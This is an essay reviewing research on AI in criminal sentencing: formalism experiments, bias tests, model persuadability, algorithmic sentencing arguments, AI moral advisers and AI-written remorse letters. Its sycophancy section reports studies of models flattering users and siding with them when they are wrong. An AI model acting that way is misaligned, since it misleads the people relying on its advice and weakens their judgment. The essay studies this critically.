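Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran edited. They suggest that experienced judges know when following precedent strictly would be unjust, and that GPT-4o lacked this judgment.

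That is a generous reading of the judges. A defendant's likeable manner can distract a judge as well as reveal something important, and the experiment can't show whether the judges were being wise or biased. It also concerned an appeal, where the defendant's personal qualities had little or no relevance under the rules. At sentencing, the law often makes them relevant. The judge who cut Morgan's sentence for his youth and troubled background was applying the law. A formalist model might therefore take mitigation seriously at sentencing, though the experiment doesn't show how much weight the model would give it.

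Posner and Saran later asked newer models, including GPT-5, which state's law should apply after a car accident, a question borrowed from a study of 61 federal judges. According to *AI jako soudce*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% for the judges. Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored only 50%.

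Neither the judges nor GPT-5 favoured the more sympathetic party, so the judges' lower score doesn't show that they were being merciful in the other 48% of cases. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that the judges had sometimes made legal or factual mistakes. He still saw the models' consistency as a possible weakness, because law students are also rigid about rules and few people would want a law student as a judge.

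The most extensive comparison suggests that models have difficulty combining rules with fairness. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments totaling about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the legal rules against what seemed just in each case. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when instructed to decide by what was just.

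Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, though still much more rigid than people. Posner and Saran's similar prompts had failed, so the effect may depend on the model or the case. Katz and Zamir's result also means that a model can answer differently when asked to predict a judge's decision than when asked for its own decision.

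This is a serious problem for sentencing, where judges have to follow the rules and do justice within them. In the burglary case, the law permits either sentence, so an instruction to follow the law doesn't tell the model which to propose. If an instruction to do what is just led the model to disregard the limits on sentencing, the court couldn't use its proposal. The judge might do better to ask the model to list the legal limits first, and then the considerations that matter within them.

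### Does the sentence change when it shouldn't?

Researchers can detect some unfair sentences without knowing what the fair sentence is. They give a model the same case twice, changing one fact that should make no difference, and see whether the sentence changes. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models this way in *LLMs on Trial*. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese court documents, varying 65 characteristics such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial online.

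They measured three kinds of unfairness. Inconsistency is how often the sentence changes when the characteristic does. Bias means the changes tend to go in one direction, such as longer sentences for men. Imbalanced inaccuracy means the model's sentences are further from the courts' real sentences for one group than for another.

One of their examples shows why comparing a model's sentences with real ones isn't enough. Suppose courts gave both men and women 150 months for an offence, and a model gave men 100 months and women 200. The model is off by 50 months for both groups, but it punishes women twice as severely. A researcher who looked only at the size of the errors would miss this difference.

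Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models. Biases were stronger for demographic characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, than for others. Models that predicted sentences more accurately also tended to be more biased. This may be because courts' own sentences contain these biases, so a model that predicts them better also reproduces more of the bias. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes related work in which models trained on Chinese criminal cases picked up the sentencing patterns and implicit biases of courts in particular regions. If this explanation is right, better prediction could make a model's sentences less just.

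Deciding which facts shouldn't matter is itself partly a moral and legal judgment. Few people would defend giving a longer sentence because the trial was online, but the characteristics tested also included the defendant's age, and youth can be a good reason for leniency. Hu and colleagues dealt with some of these cases by leaving out crimes for which a characteristic was legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case. The test works well where people broadly agree on what should be irrelevant, but it can't settle disagreements about it.

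Among the 16 models, newer ones did no better than older ones, and neither size nor country of origin had a significant effect. But 16 models are too few to rule out a modest improvement, and later results are mixed. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five newer set-ups, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. They showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them, than people do. They showed a slightly weaker halo effect than people, in which one good quality makes a person seem better in other ways, and a much weaker one when the quality was an impressive credential.

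A stronger response to victims could affect the burglary case. The victim's fear may be a good reason for a longer sentence, but the victim's supposed virtue is not. If a draft describes the victim warmly and the offender coldly, the judge should check whether the file supports either description.

### How easily do arguments sway a model?

Courts hear both sides because a good argument should be able to change the judge's mind. But a weaker case shouldn't win just because it has the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much the quality of the advocates affects the decisions of language models acting as judges.

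The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so that either outcome was defensible. Four language models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. Another 20 set-ups, each pairing a model with a setting for how long it reasons, acted as judges. Each judge received the facts and two arguments by different advocates, then named the winner.

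Each advocate appeared on either side at random, so its success should not have depended on which side had the better case. If the quality of advocacy made no difference, every advocate would win about half the time. The researchers measured persuadability as the distance from that result. If one advocate wins m1 of n cases and the other wins m2, then:

persuadability = |m1 − m2| / 2n

If an advocate wins 75 of 100 cases and its rival wins 25, the persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25, which is the difference between 75% and 50%.

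Every judge model was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were less easily swayed than some others. The strongest advocate beat the weakest about 66% to 79% of the time with these three judges, compared with about 83% to 91% for the two DeepSeek set-ups.

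A low figure might mean that a model reaches its own view of the case and sticks to it, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that at least some models have trouble telling good arguments from bad. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest figure, 63%, at its minimal reasoning setting, and it would be rash to conclude that it was the best judge.

A high figure isn't always a bad sign either, because a better advocate may notice a legal point that the other side missed. Human judges also respond to skilled lawyers, so the results don't show that models are worse. But they do suggest that if the judge in the burglary case asked a model for a sentence based on both sides' written submissions, the answer could depend on which lawyer wrote better. An offender with an overworked lawyer might then suffer twice, first when the judge read the submissions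 and again when the judge read the model's advice.

These experiments involved difficult appeals rather than sentencing, and newer models have since replaced the ones Suttle and Lillis tested. Courts considering a new model could repeat the test with sentencing submissions, keeping the facts the same while varying how well each side argues, and measure how many months the proposed sentence changes.

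### Could an algorithm come closer to the just sentence?

Frej Klem Thomsen's *Iudicium ex Machinae* (2020) defends a system whose output would ordinarily determine the sentence, rather than just advise the judge. Thomsen argues that a well-designed system would come closer to the just sentence than judges do. In his view, there is a moral reason to use the method that comes closest, so courts ought to use the system unless other reasons outweigh this one.

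A common objection is that every case is unique and no program can take account of everything. Thomsen replies that most facts about a case, such as the offender's hair colour, are irrelevant. A theory of just punishment determines which facts matter and how. A judge could still decide whether there were mitigating circumstances and enter the answer. The program would then weigh the facts, which Thomsen thinks people do badly because they rely on mental shortcuts and make up their reasons afterwards.

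However, Thomsen doesn't think the system should learn from past sentences. A program can learn to predict rain from old weather records because they show whether it rained. Court records show the sentence an offender got, but not whether it was just. Thomsen believes that courts often punish people far too severely. If he is right, a system that learned from their decisions would reproduce the injustice more consistently. He wants experts to write the rules by hand instead, based on a theory of punishment.

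Thomsen's argument therefore gives little support for using a language model that has learned from courts' past decisions. Someone could instruct a model to apply a particular theory, but the experiments above give reason to doubt it would do so consistently.

Thomsen's claim that an algorithm could come closer to the just sentence also raises the question of how anyone would know whether it had. *Artificial intelligence at sentencing*, a 2024 article in the journal AI and Ethics, examines how to decide whether an algorithm performs well enough to replace a judge, and argues that the most obvious criteria fail ethical scrutiny. Agreement with judges' sentences, an obvious criterion, is a poor test if judges are systematically too harsh.

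Theories of punishment don't yet supply a better measure. Judging sentences by their consequences requires knowing how much crime each extra month prevents and what harm it does, and the evidence is often missing. A retributive theory may show that burglary deserves more punishment than shoplifting, but not whether burglary deserves six months or twelve. Averaging the answers of experts on punishment would help only if their theories led to definite sentences.

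The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* points out that nobody can call a change an improvement without knowing what it is supposed to move towards. This is a problem for defenders of AI who say that it only has to improve on what courts do now. Someone who thinks an offender deserved six months would see a cut from 12 months to nine as progress, but someone who thinks 12 was right would think the cut made the sentence worse. Bracanovic (2026), in *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests*, uses Peter Singer's utilitarianism to challenge the belief that human judgment is irreplaceable. That gives him a standard, but people who reject utilitarianism have no reason to accept it.

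Thomsen answers that judges face the same difficulty, since they also need some view of what sentences are for and rarely state it. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that judges get sentences right, but it does not prove his own first step. Without an agreed standard, nobody can show whether the algorithm or judges come closer to a just sentence.

### Are there right answers, and what if nobody knows them?

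Thomsen argues that it wouldn't help opponents of AI if no sentence were objectively correct. If there are no right answers in ethics, judges can't give just sentences either, and using an algorithm can't be morally wrong. A less extreme view is that a range of sentences can be right for the same crime. If a burglary deserves anything from 12 to 24 months, three of the five judges in the earlier example gave an acceptable sentence, and so did the model. On this view, a model could rule out sentences that are clearly too harsh or too lenient, but the choice within the range would need some other justification.

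When people disagree about the right theory, Thomsen suggests combining several. In his example, there is a 45% chance that the correct theory recommends 30 days in prison, a 30% chance that it recommends 180 days, and a 25% chance that it recommends 135. Multiplying each sentence by its probability and adding the results gives:

0.45 × 30 + 0.30 × 180 + 0.25 × 135 ≈ 101 days

He warns that this simple average ignores how bad a mistake is under each theory, and that under many theories too much punishment is worse than too little. With his three theories and their probabilities unchanged, the best sentence depends on how these mistakes are weighed. If a day too many is as bad as a day too few, the best sentence is 135 days rather than 101, because its expected error is about 61 days instead of 64. If each day too many is three times as bad as a day too few, the best sentence falls to 30 days.

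A computer can do this arithmetic better than a judge, and writing down the assumptions would let others challenge them. But someone has to choose the theories, estimate the probabilities and decide how serious each kind of mistake is. A language model could suggest answers to all of these and would probably sound confident, but its confidence would not make the answers more reliable.

Thomsen thinks the greatest danger is political. He argues that politicians in many countries have won support by promising harsher punishment, and that judges have used their discretion to soften the effects. A government that commissioned a sentencing algorithm might build the same harshness into it, and judges would no longer be able to moderate the results. He thinks a good system would be desirable in theory, but reluctantly concludes that it may be better not to try to build one. If a system only advises,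 the judge can still reject a harsh proposal, but this protects the offender only if the judge notices that the proposal is harsh.

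## Can AI help someone work through an ethical question in a concrete case?

A judge who thinks a case through is more likely to notice that a proposed sentence is too harsh. An AI system can help with that thinking without proposing a sentence. But its reasoning may be poor, or it may mostly repeat what the judge already believes.

### From supplying facts to giving a verdict

The table shows five kinds of help that a language model could give the judge in the burglary case.

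| Kind of help | What the model might tell the judge | How the judge can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying a fact | The child's grandmother lives nearby but works nights. | Look in the file or ask the probation officer |
| Naming an overlooked consideration | A year in prison could cost the family its home. | Find out whether this is likely, then decide how much it matters |
| Testing consistency | Last month you gave probation to a burglar who cared for a disabled parent. | Compare the two cases |
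| Arguing the other side | The best argument for prison is that the victim no longer feels able to sleep at home. | Assess the argument |
| Giving a verdict | Probation is the right sentence. | No direct check |

The judge can use the first four without trusting the model's moral judgment. If the judge gave probation last month and now leans towards prison, a consistency test can show that the difference needs explaining, but not which decision was wrong. The judge may also find a difference between the cases that justifies both sentences, such as that the earlier burglar broke into an empty shop.

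People may welcome an AI that argues the other side. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants most often chose a chatbot that shared their values but challenged their decision.

A model's answer can steer the judge through what it includes, even without a verdict. An answer that included the family's home but left out the victim's sleeplessness would push the judge towards probation, even if everything in it was true.

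### Advisers that apply the user's values

In philosophy, an artificial moral adviser is an AI system that helps a person decide what is right. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) bases its design on the "ideal observer", an imaginary judge of right and wrong who is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Unlike that observer, the adviser would take account of the user's own principles. The user would choose values within limits set by moral experts, and the system would work out what those values imply. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2023) describes a related proposal in which the system would also monitor the user's body and surroundings, so it could warn a judge who was too tired to think clearly.

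A ranking of values may not be enough to produce an answer. Suppose the judge in the burglary case ranks public safety above the child's welfare. If safety always takes priority, even a 1% risk of rearrest would justify prison. If it doesn't, the system needs a figure for how much extra risk the judge would accept to keep the child with a parent, and few judges have ever set one.

*Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) points out that people's values also change, and that people often don't state or even recognise them. It proposes an alternative, iSAGE, a language model that would infer a person's values from their views and past decisions. A version for judges might show that this burglar would be the first sole carer the judge had ever sent to prison. But a person's habits may not reflect their values. If the judge had always been harsher on young men without realising it, the system could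 wrongly infer that this was one of the judge's principles.

### Advisers that ask questions

Lara and Deckers proposed a different kind of adviser in 2020, based on the way Socrates questioned people about their beliefs. Lara developed the idea further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021), calling the system SocrAI. It would ask users for their reasons rather than apply a fixed list of values. It would point out unclear words, contradictions and claims without evidence, and warn users about likely biases. Once they had made a decision, it would also suggest ways to carry it out.

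In the burglary case, an AI might ask the judge what "deserves" means here, or what evidence there is that prison would make the victim less afraid. If the judge replied that prison always reassures victims, the AI could say whether research supports that claim.

Questions are less neutral than they seem. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, note that Lara and Deckers also want the system to assess whether a user's judgment is ethically plausible. Someone would have to decide which judgments count as implausible, and that is a moral decision. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. For example, "Are you sure you want to take this child's only parent away?" comes close to recommending probation.

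### Advisers that give verdicts

The third design simply gives users a moral verdict. Delphi, a research prototype, was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's everyday moral judgments. If a user described lying to a partner to avoid hurting them, it could reply that this was wrong, understandable or OK.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2021 that nobody should follow moral advice from a machine. Nikolaj Møller explains and criticises his argument in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Sparrow thinks people should follow moral advice only from someone with moral authority, which requires having shown wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness. He argues that people recognise these qualities partly through someone's face, body and tone of voice, and that a machine can't have moral authority because it can't express itself in these ways.

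Møller replies that readers often judge a writer to be wise or compassionate from the text alone, and that a paralysed veteran who speaks through a machine can still give good moral advice. He also imagines Henry, a shy Christian who lacks any air of authority but judges well, so his family have good reason to follow his advice. Møller's test is whether the adviser is a better judge than the person asking, which depends on relevant experience and freedom from bias. In 2022, he thought no AI system had better judgment than an average adult.

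Møller's examples count against the claim about faces and voices, but Sparrow's broader worry remains. Readers trust a wise author partly because they assume the author has some experience of life, and they can't assume this about a language model. The worry applies mainly to a model's verdicts. If a model points out that the child would have to change schools, the judge can see that this could matter without thinking the model is compassionate.

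### When advice teaches and when it erodes skill

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) ask when moral advice makes people better at moral thinking. They contrast deference with what they call inspiration, in which an adviser prompts people to see something for themselves. For example, someone who points at the rain outside lets a friend see it without taking anyone's word for it.

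They point out that inspiration can work even when the source is unreliable. In one of their examples, a biologist has a colleague who always jokes that her statistics are wrong. One day the joke makes her think back over her work, and she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a judge could learn from a model's poor argument for prison by working out what is wrong with it.

People who stop practising moral judgment may become worse at it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai call this moral deskilling and think it is most likely with systems that give advice without reasons. After years of relying on such a system, a judge would be no wiser than before, and perhaps less wise. The three also criticise advisers that apply the user's own values, because people may feel that their moral work is finished once they have chosen the settings. They prefer systems that ask the user questions.

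Their argument is conceptual, and the research they cite on skills concerns other activities. Habitual use of satellite navigation harms people's spatial memory, but professionals at the board game Go improved after seeing how AI systems play. Neither finding establishes how AI advice would affect judges' skills. Go players can improve by trying a new move and seeing whether they win, but judges get no such result from a sentence.

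The three philosophers also care mainly about whether the user becomes a better person, while a court mainly needs its sentences to be just. Moral deskilling would still matter in court, because a judge who loses the ability to weigh a case may also fail to notice a bad recommendation.

How a judge uses an AI system may matter more than its design. A judge could treat the system's verdict of "probation" as a claim to test, or could ask a leading question and copy the answer it implies. As Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge, the hard part is getting people to think seriously about an adviser's output without simply accepting it.

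### How good is the reasoning?

Two models can recommend probation for very different reasons, so a test that scores only the answer can miss poor reasoning. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging that reasoning and gave each a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer should avoid.

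An invented example for the burglary case shows how the scoring works. The experts might give 3 points for considering what would happen to the child, 3 for explaining how the child's needs compare with the victim's fear, and 2 for noting that most people with a 35% risk are not rearrested. Recommending a sentence outside the legal range might carry a weight of −3, and a draft that avoids doing so earns those 3 points. A draft that meets every criterion except comparing the child's needs with the victim's fear would earn 8 of the 11 possible points, or 73%.

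The researchers tested 14 models from 2025. They focused on the models' "thinking traces", the notes a model produces before its answer. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the traces satisfied.

| What the criteria cover | Average of 14 models | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying what matters | 52.7 | 55.9 | 52.8 | 32.1 | 69.1 |
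| Reasoning clearly | 53.6 | 59.6 | 48.4 | 33.6 | 68.4 |
| Weighing considerations logically | 47.9 | 51.5 | 43.3 | 26.9 | 65.1 |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1 | 67.6 | 32.3 | 29.4 | 61.2 |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1 | 84.6 | 82.5 | 79.7 | 83.9 |

The paper's text gives an average of 41.5% for logical weighing, but the models' individual scores average 47.9%. By either average, the models were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations fit together, which is the harder part of sentencing. They also missed people with a stake in the decision. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health support.

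The differences between models are less reliable because longer traces tend to satisfy more criteria and some companies show only a summary of their model's thinking. Another language model did the grading and didn't always agree with human experts. A judge would normally read the final answer rather than the trace, and the traces' scores were only weakly to moderately related to the answers' scores.

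A low helpfulness score isn't always a fault either. In its traces, Claude often gave a detached analysis and suggested a compromise without concrete steps. That could frustrate someone who wants to know what to do, but a judge who must make the decision personally might prefer it.

Newer models may do better, but improvement in other skills doesn't guarantee it. The researchers found almost no relationship between a model's MoReBench score and its scores in mathematics or coding.

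*MoReBench* offers only an indirect comparison with human ethicists. To check the criteria, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. Strong arguments for one conclusion averaged 0.53 and strong arguments for the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side. These scores don't show that the models reason about as well as the experts, because the experts had a length limit and the formula printed in the paper can produce negative scores, so 0.53 may not mean 53% of the available points.

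Another 150 examples tested whether models could reason within a moral theory chosen by someone else, which an adviser must do to apply the user's values. The models averaged about 65% for both utilitarianism and Kant's duty-based ethics, 58% for Aristotle's ethics of character, and 57% for a theory that bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. A judge who thinks mainly in terms of character might therefore get worse help than one who thinks in terms of consequences.

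Good advice should also stay the same when the question is reworded, but ChatGPT's 2022 advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five changed with the wording. For a judge, the rewording that matters most may be one that hints at the sentence they already favour.

### Does the adviser just agree with the user?

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several behaviors that researchers have used to measure it, including accepting false claims, endorsing what someone did in a quarrel, and failing to question how they describe a situation. The last may be the hardest for a judge to notice. For example, if the judge asks how long a burglar should spend in prison, a sycophantic model may answer without mentioning probation.

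In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. A forum vote doesn't prove wrongdoing, but the forum is unlikely to have been wrong about half of these posters.

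The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

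In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggested a possible reason: the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A lawyer who prepares a sentencing argument with such a chatbot could similarly neglect the other side's case.

These experiments compared sycophantic advice with advice that didn't take the user's side, rather than with no advice. Part of the difference could therefore come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves. Nobody could check who was at fault in the personal conflicts either, so some participants may have been right to feel more confident.

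Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which included a group that made decisions without AI. Their 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as deciding how much money to share with another person. They first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or didn't, and then made their decision.

The AI system was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet on average, the conversation moved people away from their first leaning. Suppose that without advice, people who lean towards generosity would give $6 and those who lean against it would give $2. If they gave $5.50 and $2.50 after a chat, the gap would shrink from $4 to $3. The actual effect was modest, at 0.22 standard deviations, and did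 not differ significantly between moral and other tasks.

Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The advice probably helped because even a flattering chatbot mentions some things people hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank and people found the advice less useful.

The two sets of results are compatible, because advice from a sycophantic chatbot can be better than none but still worse than advice from an impartial one. The results also come from different situations, and people may defend themselves harder in a quarrel with a friend than in a task about sharing money. Moving away from a first leaning isn't always an improvement, since a judge who was right to favour probation could be persuaded to impose a prison sentence. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly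 more accurate, but in tasks without one, the researchers could show only that people felt more confident.

Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic may not do much to reduce its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a 2026 experiment in which researchers recruited 2,800 people to discuss a real dispute with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw the same warning with a description of the harm this could do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. This gives some reason to doubt that the written warnings Wisconsin requires with COMPAS scores are enough, although COMPAS is a different kind of tool.

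In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Judges who see software as neutral could be especially vulnerable to such advice. A sensible precaution is for them to leave their own view out of the prompt and ask for the best argument for each possible sentence.

### A medical comparison

Many medical AI systems advise on technical questions. The clinical decision support systems that Erler and Müller describe, for example, help doctors diagnose patients accurately. A program that predicted what an unconscious patient would choose would come closer to giving moral advice.

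Suppose a woman has had a severe stroke and left no instructions about life support. A program trained on her letters and past medical decisions estimates an 80% chance that she would refuse it. Researchers could test such a program on conscious patients by comparing its predictions with their answers, although people may want different things once they are seriously ill.

Even with an accurate prediction, the doctors and family would have to make moral judgments about how far her earlier attitudes should bind her now, and whether 80% is high enough when a mistake could end a life she wanted to continue. But the prediction is clearly useful, because a patient's wishes normally carry great weight in decisions about their treatment.

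A judge has no equivalent of the patient to consult, because neither the burglar's wishes nor the victim's settle the sentence. Even a program that predicted both perfectly would not have found the right sentence. Success with patients would therefore be weak evidence that AI can give good moral advice on sentencing.

### Aids to a judge's own reasoning

Donohue proposes that software should help judges exercise their discretion without taking it over. He suggests, among other things, showing judges how their colleagues decided similar cases and why. The US Sentencing Commission's platform already provides data on past sentences, but reasons would be more useful. A judge told that seven of ten colleagues chose probation for similar burglars would learn only that prison is the less common choice. If the judge also learned that six of the seven relied on a drug treatment programme that isn't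 available in this case, the majority's choice would seem much less persuasive.

Such a system would need good records of judges' reasons. Donohue acknowledges that American federal judges need not explain their sentences in depth, as long as they show that they considered the relevant factors. A language model asked to summarise thin records might supply plausible reasons that no judge had. Courts would probably have to ask judges for fuller explanations first, which would take time.

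One of the AI assistants he proposes to counter judges' biases could ask the judge to write down a provisional sentence before seeing the 35% estimate, and then to explain any change. This might reveal whether the figure had made preventing crime seem like the only purpose of the sentence. The assistant could also ask the judge to make the best case for the sentence they had rejected.

Donohue presents these as proposals and doesn't test them. Conlon and Schwardmann's results are somewhat encouraging because a conversation moved people away from their first leaning, but their participants weren't judges and weren't deciding anyone's punishment. The JudgeGPT trial in Pakistan involved judges, but it didn't measure whether they considered more of the relevant reasons.

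Researchers could test whether a prompt reduces bias without agreeing on the correct sentence. They could give judges the burglary file, prompt a random half to argue for the sentence they didn't favour, and count how many in each group discussed both the child and the victim. They could also change the offender's name in some files. If the name affected sentences less among judges who received the prompt, that would be evidence that the prompt had reduced bias.

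## Can AI advice take account of context and of differing values?

A prompt can make a judge think harder about what is in the file, but it can't supply missing information. In court, the judge in the burglary case sees whether the offender seems ashamed and hears how the child is coping. An AI system that works from the file may have none of this. Its answers may also fit some people's values better than others', which matters because a court serves people who disagree about punishment.

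### What the record leaves out

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use two short formulas to compare a risk tool's prediction with a judge's:

tool's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X stands for recorded facts, U for relevant facts that only the judge sees, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as the offender's manner or the judge's tiredness. The functions f and g describe how the tool and the judge, respectively, turn their inputs into a prediction.

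The same cue can often either inform or mislead a judge. If a burglar stares at the floor throughout the hearing, the reason could be shame, boredom, fear, medication or a habit of looking down when an older person speaks. A judge who knows the reason has learned something, but one who guesses wrongly may add months to the sentence for insolence.

Evidence from bail decisions suggests that judges often guess wrongly. In their New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict what judges would decide rather than how defendants would behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this program would have prevented more missed court dates than the judges did. It could copy the judges' usual habits but not their reactions to things that the data left out. If those reactions had mostly rested on useful information, the program should have done worse than the judges.

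Some judges use the extra information well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, some of whom made better decisions than they would have by following a tool's recommendations. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial. The sample is small, but it suggests that judges differ in how well they pick out what matters, so giving them all more context would help some more than others.

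Judges also don't necessarily use all the context they have. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton, which the same review covers, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in two British courts.

All of this evidence concerns prediction, where researchers can eventually compare the judge's guess with what happened. Remorse also matters at sentencing because many people think that someone who sincerely regrets a crime deserves less punishment. No later record shows whether the burglar was sincere, so a judge who misreads remorse may never find out.

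### Would a fuller file solve the problem?

A risk score uses a fixed list of inputs, but a language model can read a whole pre-sentence report, letters from the family and a transcript of the hearing. In the formulas, this moves some of U into X. This could work well for family circumstances. If a report explains who looks after a defendant's child and when the grandmother works, a model can take that into account. If the report doesn't mention children, the model can at least suggest that the judge ask about them.

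A fuller file also contains more noise. A probation officer who writes that the burglar "appeared sullen" records an impression as fact, and neither the judge nor the model can infer what the officer saw. A video would show the burglar looking down but not why.

Software can also give weight to words without accounting for their meaning in a case. In *Could AI play a role in the justice system?*, Lensen and Betkier (2022) describe a program they trained on 302 New Zealand assault cases, with sentences from zero to 14.5 years. On 50 new cases, its average error was just under 12 months. It associated "firearm" and "young person" with longer sentences, and "Facebook" with shorter ones. The link with "firearm" makes sense, but the researchers couldn't explain the other two. "Young person" might usually have referred to the victim, in which case a program that matched phrases could have predicted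 a longer sentence for a young offender because the same phrase described them.

A modern language model is much less likely to confuse the two, because it uses the whole sentence as context. But its advice still depends on how much weight it gives the offender's youth, and a longer case file doesn't determine what that weight should be.

### An apology written with AI

AI-generated material can make moral cues harder to read. It did so in two recent sentencing cases, although no AI system advised the judge on the sentence in either case.

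In February 2026, LawFuel's *Judge vs ChatGPT* described a case in Christchurch, New Zealand. Michae Win had burned down the house she rented and later assaulted people who came to help or arrest her. She offered two letters of apology. According to the transcript quoted in ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*, Judge Tom Gilbert asked two AI tools to "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending". The results were so similar to Win's letters that he concluded AI had written hers, with small changes. She admitted using AI to "help".

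In the Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*, Gilbert calls AI a good tool and notes that some people are better with words than others, but says a computer-generated letter does little to show that remorse is genuine. The prosecutor accepts that using AI doesn't mean Win felt no remorse.

Gilbert started from a sentence of 45 months and took off 15% for the guilty pleas, 20% for Win's background and mental health, and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Win's lawyer had asked for 10% for remorse, which would have made the sentence 24.75 months, a little over two months shorter. The letters may not account for all of that difference. Win had offered to pay reparation but saved nothing towards it, and Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* also quotes Gilbert as saying that even 5% might seem "reasonably generous".

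AI makes such letters less useful as evidence of remorse. Suppose that, of 100 remorseful offenders and 100 unremorseful ones, 80 of the remorseful and 20 of the unremorseful used to write a thoughtful letter. A thoughtful letter was then four times as likely to come from a remorseful offender. If AI allows all 200 to produce one, a letter no longer distinguishes the two groups. Remorseful offenders then lose a way to show their remorse, even if they write every word themselves.

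The old letters favored articulate offenders and those with helpful relatives, so they were never perfect evidence. AI removes some of that unfairness. Judges may now look for things that are harder to fake, such as repaying the victim, but that is hard for an offender with no money.

### The victim's video in *State v. Horcasitas*

In Arizona in 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road rage confrontation, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter. At the sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of her brother delivered a statement she had written. The figure said it was an AI recreation and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness.

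Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal ruling at length, reports that the judge responded to the video, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and imposed 10.5 years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

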